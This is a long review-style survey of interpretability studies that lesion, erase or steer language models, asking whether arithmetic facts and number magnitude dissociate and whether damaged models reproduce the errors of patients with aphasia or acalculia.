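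Sasaki and colleagues then searched for the subspace of the activations that carried each difference. They took the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another, and put both into a third. If the model uses the two differences, its answer should follow their sum. The intervention succeeded more often than a version with the two quantities expressed on a common scale, although that version also beat chance. The two subspaces had 1,024 dimensions in total, compared with the single direction in the Qwen comparison study, so they could easily have carried other information.

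If number and unit are separate inputs to a comparison, damage to either could make the comparison fail. A model that can no longer identify three dozen as more than 28 may have lost the meaning of "dozen" and not its representation of how large numbers are. An experimenter would need comparisons both with and without units to distinguish the two. Arithmetic would be a further check, since losing the meaning of "dozen" should not affect 7 × 8, but the researchers did not test arithmetic after their interventions.

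### Erasing magnitude

Most of these experiments replace a model's information about magnitude with information from another input. The closest thing to a lasting loss appears in an informal blog post, *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line* (Yadav, 2026). Yadav projected a magnitude subspace out of every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model's accuracy at judging whether one number was larger than another fell from 0.91 to 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

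Erasing random eight-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy to 0.67 on average, so random damage accounts for 24 of the 38 points lost when magnitude was erased. The reported spread across random erasures was 0.15. If that is the standard deviation and the results are roughly normal, about one random erasure in six would do at least as much harm as erasing magnitude. The result suggests that the magnitude subspace matters, but the evidence is much weaker than the fall from 0.91 to 0.53 implies on its own.

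The post is more informative about what the subspace contains. To compare 4,521 with 873, a model only has to notice that the first number has more digits. To compare 4,521 with 7,310, it has to look at the leading digits. Yadav erased the information about length and about leading digits separately. The accuracies were:

| Information erased | Numbers of equal length | Numbers of different lengths |
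|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Leading digit | about 0.50 | not reported |

The magnitude subspace overlapped heavily with the subspace for digit count (cosine about 0.89) and much less with the one for the leading digit (about 0.43). Erasing magnitude therefore seems to have mostly erased how many digits a number has. A model could lose this information and still correctly rank 7 above 3.

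Yadav calls the contrast between length and leading digits a double dissociation. The missing score in the table makes this hard to check, because the claim requires that erasing the leading digit impairs comparisons between numbers of different lengths less than erasing the number of digits does. Even with a suitable score, both columns would measure magnitude judgments, so the contrast would show that the model uses two kinds of information to compare numerals, but not that it keeps arithmetic facts separate from magnitude. The post reports no arithmetic results after any of the erasures.

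The results were also less clear in a model with 7 billion parameters. Erasing the magnitude subspace again reduced comparison performance to near guessing, from about 0.92 to 0.55, but the post gives no random control for this model. Erasing length had a less selective effect than before, perhaps because the larger model has other ways to get the same information.

### When steering fails

Yadav also steered the model by adding a magnitude direction from one context, such as population, to its middle layers while it judged numbers in another, such as distance. This shifted the judgments, but random directions shifted them about as much, so he does not count the result as evidence.

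A failed attempt like this does not show that steering magnitude is impossible. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering can vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how much such choices matter in 17 models, using concepts such as Paris. They set the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation:

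h′ = h + c‖h‖d

The direction d has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and c is the fraction of that length to add. Without this scaling, adding a vector of the same length could affect some models much more than others. The effect grew with c up to a point, then shrank as stronger steering degraded the model's output. In the Qwen3 models, steering worked best about four fifths of the way through the layers, so Yadav's middle layers may have been a poor choice.

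Wu and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the size of numbers in all 17 models. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, some of these neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they were not just detecting digits. Wu and colleagues did not silence or steer the number neurons, so the audit does not show what those neurons contribute to comparison or arithmetic.

A model can also get a comparison wrong without having lost magnitude information. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes an undamaged Llama 3.1 8B that always answered wrongly when asked in chat format whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, but always answered correctly in a plain question-and-answer format. An intervention that disturbed how the model handles the format could therefore look like a loss of magnitude information.

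### Steering the answer to a sum

Juan and colleagues, by contrast, steered arithmetic but did not test comparison. They found 22 directions in Gemma 4 12B that control its answers to additions and subtractions, then tested whether directions learned on one operation would also control the other. On a scale where random directions score 0 and directions learned on the target task score 100, the transferred directions scored 77 on average when both tasks were presented as text or both as images.

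Directions learned on text worked less well on images, and those learned on images worked less well on text. For the same operation, they scored 53 on average. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the other format raised the score to 91. The model seems to arrange numbers in much the same way in both formats but along different directions, as Hu and colleagues found across tasks. Removing the directions for text might therefore largely spare the same sums in images.

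These directions come from layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer, so damaging them might impair reporting a number more than calculating it. The researchers tested only sums and differences, not multiplication or number comparison. Asking the steered model which of two numbers is larger would show whether the directions also affect magnitude judgments.

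## Has any language model shown a double dissociation for number?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have damaged the parts of a model that support arithmetic facts, separately damaged the parts that support magnitude in the same model, and tested both abilities after each. Researchers have shown something like each half of a double dissociation, but in separate experiments with different tests.

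*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one of the clearest examples of a selective loss of arithmetic. The experiment switched off the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for grade-school word problems. Performance fell by about 60 percent on arithmetic and 41 percent on word problems, but by only 1 percent on general tasks. Switching off five random heads left arithmetic almost unchanged. The tests with random heads also covered programming, reading and general knowledge, but not choosing the larger of two numbers. The experiments with the loss-curvature edit also left out that comparison, and the experiments that disturbed magnitude did not test arithmetic.

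We can't join these halves into one double dissociation. BRI and LEC form a convincing pair because both took the same tests, so each has a score for multiplication and one for magnitude. In the experiments on models, one of the two scores is always missing, and the missing score could easily be low. For example, the five heads that matter for arithmetic may bring the numbers to the place where the model writes its answer. A model without them might fail to compare 68 and 73 for the same reason it fails to add them.

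### Forty-six tasks in six models

In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment with *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether a model's neurons divide up in the same broad way as the networks of the human brain. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple operations on lists of numbers), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

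Every problem came with an altered version that has a different answer. For example, the altered version of "86 + 15 =" is "86 + 16 =", which changes the answer from 101 to 102. Han and colleagues ran both versions and gave each MLP neuron a score:

score = (value on the original − value on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's value is 5 on the original and 2 on the altered version, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A neuron with the same value on both versions scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

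For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then tested whether those neurons mattered for a different task. For example, to test whether neurons selected for subject–verb agreement matter for addition, they would run the model on "86 + 15 =" but give those neurons the values they take on "86 + 16 =". The model's answer should shift from 101 towards 102 if addition depends on these neurons, and remain 101 otherwise.

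The researchers did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table shows the average losses, in points, by the domain of the selected neurons.

| Domain of the neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
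|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning form a clear double dissociation here. Changing language neurons barely affected the other domains, and changing neurons from the other domains lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. The researchers selected neurons on one task, tested them on another, and averaged over every pair, so the result does not rest on two extreme cases picked from many lesions. The contrast between domains held in each of the six models, although it was not statistically reliable for social reasoning.

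Shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the pattern either. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but did not separate those kinds from one another.

The size of the losses is harder to compare with a patient's. Giving neurons values from another problem removes information and also supplies evidence for a wrong answer, which a stroke does not do. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried ordinary ablations. The average loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with swapped values, but only 8.0 when they replaced the neurons' values with averages and 6.2 when they set them to zero. The large losses therefore mostly measure how strongly the swapped values push the model toward wrong answers. With the ordinary ablations, the losses in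 other domains also shrank, to less than one point, so the damage was still selective.

Larger lesions were also less selective. When the researchers swapped the values of the top 5 percent of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points across domains.

### Could sorting stand in for magnitude?

This study classes both arithmetic and number sorting as formal reasoning, so comparing domains can't show whether one can be impaired without the other. Sorting is among the closest of the 46 tasks to a magnitude judgment. The useful results would be how ablating arithmetic neurons affects sorting and how ablating sorting neurons affects arithmetic. The supplement's tables don't include these results because they give only averages by domain, by model and by method.

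The published average for formal reasoning, 32.0 points, doesn't rule out a complete separation between sorting and arithmetic. The domain's 20 tasks form 380 ordered pairs, of which only 18 combine sorting with one of the nine arithmetic tasks. If none of those 18 ablations had any effect, the other pairs would only have to average 33.6 points to produce the same overall average.

The supplement also appears to have swapped the descriptions of two tasks. It describes number sorting as filling in the missing number in a list such as "9, ?, 2, 1, 0, 0", and number sequences as putting −43.7, 7.1, 1.2 and 11.6 in order. A result labelled as number sorting could therefore be for the sequence task.

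Even the missing figures would provide little evidence about magnitude, because of how the researchers altered the problems. In the sorting task, they changed "ascending" to "descending" and left the numbers alone. A neuron that represents the size of 7.1 identically under both instructions scores zero, so the method can't select it, and copying its value from the altered problem would change nothing. The ablation would mainly affect neurons that represent the direction of the sort or the number to write first.

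One of the coding tasks has the same limitation. The model has to compare two numbers to work out what a program with a line such as "if score >= 3" returns, but the altered version reverses the comparison sign and keeps the numbers. Changing the score from 5 to 2 would have been a better test of magnitude.

If arithmetic neurons also affect sorting, the reason might be that both tasks end with writing a number. Juan and colleagues compared a model's internal state just before it writes the result of a calculation with its state when it only has to repeat a number, as in "Repeat this number: 43". They compared how the state changes from one number to another in each task, on a scale where 1 means the changes point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.69 between repeating and calculating, and 0.66 between two sets of calculations. By another measure, based on the distances between numbers,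 repeating and calculating were somewhat less similar than the two sets of calculations (0.52 against 0.63). Damage to this state could impair sums, sorting and the repetition of a number together, without affecting stored facts or magnitude.

### Arithmetic and greater-than in one model

Only one of these studies directly compares the parts of a single model that do arithmetic with the parts that compare numbers, and it does so in an appendix. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuits that perform ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that recovers at least 85 percent of the model's performance on a task. The tasks included the greater-than problem from Hanna's earlier GPT-2 study. In Llama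 3 8B, they also found a circuit for simple sums, differences and products, such as "25 + 3 =".

The arithmetic and greater-than circuits did not overlap especially much, but it is hard to tell whether this means they are separate systems, because the measure of overlap is limited by the difference in their sizes. It divides the number of connections the two circuits share by the number that belong to at least one of them. The arithmetic circuit contained only 0.15 percent of the model's connections, while greater-than circuits contained 1.05 percent on average across the five models. If Llama's greater-than circuit was about average in size, the overlap could not exceed 0.15/1.05 ≈ 0.14, even if it contained every arithmetic connection. For comparison, the median overlap between two of the main tasks was 0.11.

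Circuits for very similar tasks can also have low overlap. When Hanna and colleagues rephrased the greater-than problem as a range of prices or a rising sequence of numbers, the circuits for the different versions overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31.

A more informative measure is whether one task's circuit can do another task. To find out, the researchers let the circuit process the original problem and feed every other connection values from an altered one. They then calculate a score called faithfulness:

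F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_intact − m_altered)

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Suppose m is 4 when the whole model processes the original problem, −4 when the whole model processes the altered problem, and 0.8 when only the circuit processes the original. Then F = 4.8/8 = 0.6, so the circuit recovers 60 percent of the difference.

Circuit overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree sharply. Llama's circuits for the sentence about a war and the bare expression "1842 < 18" overlapped very little, but their faithfulness on each other's task suggested that they were highly similar. For arithmetic and greater-than, Hanna and colleagues report only the overlap. They didn't damage either circuit and then test the other ability, so their result doesn't show whether each ability can fail without the other.

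The study's main comparison had the same ambiguity. It was between tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. Overlap barely separated the two kinds, with a median of 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between tasks of different kinds. Faithfulness separated them better, with a median of at least 0.11 between tasks of the same kind and at most 0.05 between tasks of different kinds.

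### Calculating and spelling out

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) used the same kind of circuit analysis to test whether a model's circuits depend mainly on the input or on the ability a task requires. It covered five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, written either in digits or in words. In another, they had to spell out the same expression as "two times one plus three" without calculating it. If circuits depended mainly on the input, calculating and spelling out should use the same circuit. If they depended on the ability required, the two tasks should use different circuits, but calculation should use the same circuit for digits and words.

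The results mostly favour the ability required. The table shows raw faithfulness scores in Qwen3-8B for circuits containing 2.5 percent of the model's connections.

| Circuit found for | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

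The circuit for calculating in words performed as well on digits as the circuit for digits did. The two formats shared less in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model from another family, where the scores were 0.26 and 0.41.

Calculating and spelling out numbers are less clearly separated. The spelling circuit recovered 0.48 on calculation, 80 percent of what the calculation circuit recovered. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the fixed circuit size gave the spelling circuit more connections than it needed, and its calculation score did fall when they used the smallest circuit that could still do the spelling task. They also warn that low overlap doesn't show that two circuits work independently, because a few shared connections may matter a great deal to both tasks. The overlap measure counts every connection equally.

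This contrast most resembles the one seen in patients GOD and SMA, who misread digits but could still calculate. Neither their cases nor these circuits show whether knowledge of arithmetic facts can be impaired while understanding of magnitude is spared, and none of the ten tasks required choosing the larger number.

*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared activations without intervening on them. Equations and ordinary sentences occupied separate regions. Word problems formed a third cluster, rather than alternating between the other two as they might if a model first read the story and then did the sum. Yet in the circuit study, the word-problem circuit in Qwen3-8B scored 0.60 on bare calculation, the same as the calculation circuit. The model solved only 37 percent of the word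 problems, so that circuit is less certain than the others. Still, activations for different tasks can evidently form separate clusters even when the tasks depend on much the same connections.

### Ablating language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas with brain scans. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the units (individual entries in the residual stream) that responded more strongly to the sentences. Setting the most selective 1 percent to zero ruined performance on language tests in all ten models they tested this way. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", a damaged Llama model produced "of An O of An O of". Zeroing the same number of random units had little effect on test performance.

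AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that after their language ablation, a model can't do any task posed in words. The ablation therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation between language and reasoning. The model's failure is closer to secondary acalculia.

This seems to conflict with the results of Han and colleagues, whose language ablations barely affected reasoning. The choice of units may explain the difference. Hanna and colleagues point out that some units in these models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that setting these outliers to zero can wreck a model whatever the units normally do. A method that selects units by large differences in activation is likely to include them. The comparison with random units may not rule this out, because outliers are rare and a random set can easily miss most of them. Zeroing alone probably doesn't explain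 the damage, since Han and colleagues also zeroed language neurons in one model and the damage to other domains stayed below one point.

To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic problems. They then removed the most selective units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. They expected accuracy to fall more on harder questions, and to fall more than it did after removing random units. Only three of ten models clearly showed this pattern. Even in those three, the units may respond to difficulty in general, because the brain network that inspired the test is active during many kinds of demanding task. The method might be better at finding number units if it compared number problems with equally hard problems of another kind.

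### A dividing line inside number

A separation between language and arithmetic is a different finding from a separation between arithmetic facts and magnitude. If a model had one system for language and another for everything to do with numbers, damage to the number system would impair both 7 × 8 and the choice between 68 and 73, but leave grammar intact. If a model instead had separate systems for language, arithmetic facts and magnitude, damage to either number system would also leave grammar intact. Both models could produce the contrast between domains that Han and colleagues found, but only the second could produce the dissociation between facts and magnitude seen in patients BRI and LEC.

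The triple-code model instead groups arithmetic facts with memorized phrases, such as the prayers that BOO lost. A language model organized in this way should use some of the same parts to recite a poem and to complete "7 × 8 =", and other parts to judge size. The loss-curvature edit is weak evidence for this overlap, because it harmed both recitation and arithmetic. The comparisons with grammar are barely relevant to the triple-code model. Kisako and colleagues cite patients, described by Rosemary Varley and others in 2005, who had severe trouble with grammar but could still calculate. These patients do not contradict the model, because someone can lose the ability to build sentences and still keep memorized phrases.

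The arithmetic problems in the two largest comparisons also had little to do with the times table. Kisako and colleagues used expressions with three numbers, the last two up to 50. Han and colleagues combined multiplication with division and used problems such as 666 / 18. Either study could have found a perfect separation between language and arithmetic without testing any product that most adults know by heart.

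An apparent split within arithmetic would also need careful interpretation. Feucht and colleagues set to zero every MLP neuron in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B except the 28 they had identified as addition neurons. Accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 86 percent, and most of the errors involved larger numbers. The 28 neurons respond to numbers in repeating cycles, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the selection probably missed some neurons with longer cycles, which large sums need. If so, the ablation removed only part of a single mechanism, and the errors would not show that the model had kept its memorized small sums but lost a separate ability to calculate large ones.

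## Do damaged networks make the errors that patients make?

Damaged language models can make most of the kinds of errors people with aphasia make, but usually in different proportions. The closest matches come from trying many lesions and keeping the best. There is much less to compare for arithmetic, because most studies of damaged networks count the wrong answers without describing them.

### Why wrong answers are informative

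When patient BRI got a multiplication problem wrong, she usually gave the sum instead of the product. A damaged network could match her score by answering most problems with 12 or by repeating the question, but that would not be evidence that it had failed in the same way.

Matching a patient's errors is better evidence of a shared cause than matching her scores, because fewer systems can do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network that fails for the same reason as the patient always matches both her scores and her mix of wrong answers. Among networks that fail for other reasons, one in five matches her scores, but only one in fifty matches her errors as well. Matching her scores would then favour a shared cause by 5 to 1, and matching both would favour it by 50 to 1.

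Healthy people's errors have a pattern too. People often give the answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 48 (6 × 8) for 6 × 7. Christianson and Becker argue that a plausible model of multiplication must reproduce at least the characteristic mix of human error types and the problem-size effect, which is that people are slower and make more errors when the numbers are larger.

A damaged network and a patient can make the same errors for uninteresting reasons. In the times table, 24 is the answer to both 3 × 8 and 4 × 6, while 49 is the answer only to 7 × 7. A network that picked wrong answers at random from the table would therefore give 24 more often than 49, and a patient might do the same for different reasons.

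### Small networks that learn arithmetic

In 1992 McCloskey and Lindemann presented MATHNET, a network model of how people recall multiplication facts. Lories, Aubrun and Seron lesioned it in 1994, varying the location and amount of damage. *Multiplication Number Facts* (Edelman, Abdi and Valentin, 1996) reviews MATHNET and two other times-table networks against data from healthy people and brain-damaged patients. These data include the problem-size effect, errors, and the use of rules and strategies. All three networks model only the times table, so even a perfect match with patients' multiplication errors would cover only half of the double dissociation.

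In *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations*, Gawin (2024) damaged number encoding and fact memory separately. One network used 30 units to learn a compact code for each number from 0 to 81. Another, with 900 hidden units, learned to link the codes for two numbers to the code for their sum. Gawin removed some units from one network at a time, then trained it. The table shows how much each network could still learn.

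| Network damaged | Units removed | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Number codes | 40% | 100% |
| Number codes | 50% | 98.8% |
| Number codes | 60% | 62.2% |
| Memory for sums | 10% | 100% |
| Memory for sums | 12% | 98.8% |
| Memory for sums | 50% | 51.9% |

Gawin concludes that even relatively minor damage can cause difficulties with arithmetic. But the memory network's scores are consistent with a set of 81 sums, and if so, removing 12 percent of its units made it lose only one fact.

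The results can't be compared with patients' errors, because Gawin reports only the share of correct answers. Gawin also didn't pass the damaged number codes to the memory network, so we don't know what addition errors they would have caused.

Neither lesion simulates a loss of the sense of magnitude. The first network only had to tell numbers apart, and nothing in its training made the code for 7 more like the code for 8 than like the code for 70. The second appears to have learned purely by rote. When Gawin trained it on 80 percent of the sums, it got all the others wrong.

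The timing of the damage also affects which kind of disorder a network models. Gawin took the idea of damaging networks from Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice, who in 1991 modelled an acquired disorder by damaging a network that had already learned to read. The damaged network made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read a word as another with a related meaning. Gawin damaged the networks before training them, to model a developmental disorder.

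McCloskey notes that research on patients assumes the damaged system was once normal. In developmental dyscalculia, by contrast, the rest of the child's brain develops around the fault. The number-code network probably adapted in a similar way, since it learned every number without 40 percent of its units but took 74 rounds of training instead of 38. Removing the same units after training would probably have done more harm, because the remaining units would not have been trained to work without them.

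### Symptoms in damaged language models

Research on language loss is further along, because clinicians have long sorted the errors of aphasia into types. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They set between a quarter and all of the weights to zero in one attention or MLP matrix at a time. They gave the damaged models prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests free writing, word and sentence comprehension, and repetition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model checked each answer for 21 symptoms.

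The researchers had it mark 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, in the same way. The table gives the percentage of texts with each symptom.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

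A sixth of the AphasiaBank texts came from people without aphasia, and some of the model texts came from intact models, so neither column measures only the effects of damage. But this can hardly explain why trouble finding words was over 70 times as common in people as in models.

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. Speech-language pathologists marked the symptoms in 561 texts. The combinations fitted a classical type of aphasia in 50 of the 306 human texts but in none of the 255 model texts. At the human rate, about 42 of the model texts would have fitted. Most of the human texts did not fit a classical type either, so failing to fit one does not by itself make a model's output unlike a patient's.

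Roll and colleagues conclude that the typical patterns of aphasia depend heavily on how the human brain learns and processes language, and do not follow from just any damage to a language system.

### Studies that report a match

In January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They tried to induce Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out grammatical words, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but conveys little meaning.

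The researchers used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks, or experts, in every layer. They trained copies of each model further on transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to that training. They then damaged up to 2 percent of the units in the original models, starting with the highest-ranked, mainly by overwriting their weights with random values.

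The models were tested on text versions of tasks from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. The battery combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a quotient from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored about 94 to 95, just above the cutoff. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units.

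This shows that the selected units matter for language, but it is weak evidence that damaging them produces a particular type of aphasia. The quotient measures severity, so a model that had lost only repetition could get the same score as one that had lost only naming. In OLMo, the Broca-targeted and Wernicke-targeted lesions ended at similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke-targeted lesions lowered the score faster, but this does not show that the two kinds of lesion caused different kinds of errors.

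The evidence about the errors themselves comes from one prompt, "How are you today?". OLMoE gave only a minimal affirmation after a Broca-targeted lesion, and OLMo replied "You are not an AI model." after a Wernicke-targeted lesion. A separate classifier distinguished Broca-like from Wernicke-like output, but the researchers ran it on the models they had trained on patients' speech, not on the damaged ones.

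Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared errors more closely. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, to name the 175 pictures in a clinical test. For each of 278 patients, they counted responses in seven categories, such as correct answers, words with a related meaning, invented words and no response. They then looked for damage to the model that reproduced each patient's counts, within the normal variation between two tests of the same patient.

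The researchers damaged the network by adding random noise to the weights of one layer. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, each with 50 random draws, for a total of 200,000 runs. For 79.5 percent of the patients, at least one run matched all seven categories. For 97.8 percent, at least one run matched six or more.

The size of the search explains much of this success. When Yang and colleagues took the median over the 50 draws instead of the best one, the share of patients with at least six matching categories fell from 97.8 to 55.8 percent. They also compared five randomly drawn settings with five artificial profiles, made by shuffling each category's counts independently. The real settings matched at least six categories for 34.9 percent of patients and the artificial profiles for 25.8 percent, but the two did about equally well when five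 matches were enough. The damaged model therefore reproduces some of the tendency of patients' errors to occur together, but the headline figures overstate how much.

It also largely failed to reproduce one type of error, in which some patients often replace a word with a real word that sounds similar. In patients for whom this was the main error, it made up about 38 percent of responses. In the model, the average never exceeded about 8 percent, even in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues argue that because the model does not look up words by their sound, damage more often turns a word into a non-word than into a similar-sounding real one.

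### Two kinds of aphasia from the same heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) gives a reason to distrust some apparent matches. The study trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. It added a category for "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets, which no patient produces.

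An earlier method judged lesions by how closely a model's text resembled patients' transcripts. By that measure, a damaged Pythia model counted as having Wernicke's aphasia even though its answer ended with "THEFORTWE" repeated over and over. In tests of this method across 42 combinations of model, task and target, the classifier accepted the result in only 2.

The researchers' own method succeeded in 38 of the 42. It ranked attention heads by how strongly removing each one alone pushed the answer towards the target type. It then removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, and restored any that it did not need to remove. The 38 is probably an overestimate because the same classifier guided the search and judged the result, although human experts agreed with 90 percent of the classifier's labels on answers from lesioned models.

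In 13 cases, the researchers found both a Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion for the same model and task. Two lesions of a and b heads, each chosen at random from a model's N heads, would share ab/N heads on average. For Llama-2-13B-chat retelling Cinderella, the lesions contained 101 and 109 of 1,600 heads, so they would share about 7 by chance, but they shared 37. Across all 13 pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with about 165 expected by chance.

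One pair accounts for 220 of those shared heads, but without it the contrast is even stronger, with 297 shared heads against about 70 expected. Ties in the rankings could also have inflated the overlap. Some heads had no effect on the target probability when removed alone, so they tied, and both searches took them in the same fixed order. Leaving out heads that tied in both rankings still gives 383 shared heads against 156 expected.

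The overlap is larger than expected by chance, but it doesn't show that Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia share a special circuit. The lesioned models showed the intended aphasia type in only 1 of 184 scored answers to other prompts, although their language was usually worse on those prompts too. Many of the shared heads may be important for language generally. The overlap also doesn't rule out a double dissociation, which doesn't require entirely separate parts.

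Steering imitated the two types more reliably than lesions did. The researchers subtracted a model's average activation on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the resulting direction to the model's activations as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models with lesions. But a direction built from patients' speech can make a model sound like a patient without reproducing the fault that makes the patient speak that way.

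### Why the results disagree

The most important difference is how the researchers chose their lesions. Roll and colleagues averaged over thousands of lesions without selecting them for resemblance to patients, while Yang and colleagues looked for the lesion that best matched each patient. Both results can be correct if most damage to a language model is unlike aphasia but a few lesions resemble it. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance when they selected for it.

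Some measures also reveal a mismatch more easily than others. A model that repeats one phrase forever and a patient who struggles to find words can have the same severity score, but a list of their symptoms would show the difference. A one-word picture-naming answer is unlikely to show repetition loops, the most common model symptom in the table above. Roll and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, which encouraged such loops. In the October study, even some intact models looped under this rule until the researchers penalized repetition.

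The kind of damage may also matter. In *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, Small (1991) objected that the usual way of lesioning networks did not adequately explain what happens in the brain. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that zeroing weights is unrealistic because damaged brain tissue often remains active. This is one reason they and the January study scrambled weights instead.

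The evidence is mixed. In an early comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues matched all seven categories for 36.5 percent of patients using noise, but for only 26.5 and 6.7 percent using two methods that silenced units completely. The researchers describe these two methods as having essentially the same effect, so the gap between them is surprising and makes the advantage of noise harder to interpret. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero, so zeroing alone probably does not explain their findings.

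### What this suggests for number

No one appears to have published a test like the Text Aphasia Battery for number that sorts the errors of damaged models and of people with acalculia into the same categories. The evidence so far consists mostly of scores and a few example errors.

Those examples do not look much like the patients' errors. In the sheep problem and the factorization of 799, the damaged models each got a single digit wrong. BRI gave sums instead of products, and MAR sometimes gave a difference larger than the number he started with. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but Levy and Geva found that an intact Llama model also tends to get single digits wrong in long sums. The damage may therefore have made an ordinary model error more common without creating anything like acalculia.

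The aphasia studies also show how a search for number lesions could mislead. Suppose a researcher looks for heads whose removal makes a model fail at 7 × 8, then for heads whose removal makes it pick 68 over 73 as the larger number. Both searches could select heads that the model needs for almost everything, as the searches for Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers may have done. The two lesions would then overlap even if the model had separate systems for arithmetic facts and magnitude. And if each lesion produced its intended error only on the problems used to find it, the researcher could learn little about either system from the errors.

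## What would a fair test in a language model require?

In a fair test, the researcher would ablate different parts in two copies of the same model, then test each copy on both arithmetic facts and magnitude. The researcher would have to use one set of problems to find the parts to ablate and another to test the effects, and show that random damage of the same severity has a different effect. Without these precautions, an ablated model's scores can mislead us about what the missing part did.

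### Values the model never computes

Later layers learn to respond to the values that earlier layers normally produce. An ablation can give them values that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the information the ablation removed.

Ablating a circular number code can easily produce a point that represents no number. In an idealized code with a period of 10, the ten digits lie evenly around a circle. Zeroing both coordinates moves every digit to the centre, where no digit lies. Mean ablation does the same, because the average of ten evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre. Changing only one coordinate can also move a number off the circle. In a code with a period of 100, the number 0 lies at (1, 0) and 25 at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of 0 with the second coordinate of 25 gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, while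 every number in the code is exactly 1 away.

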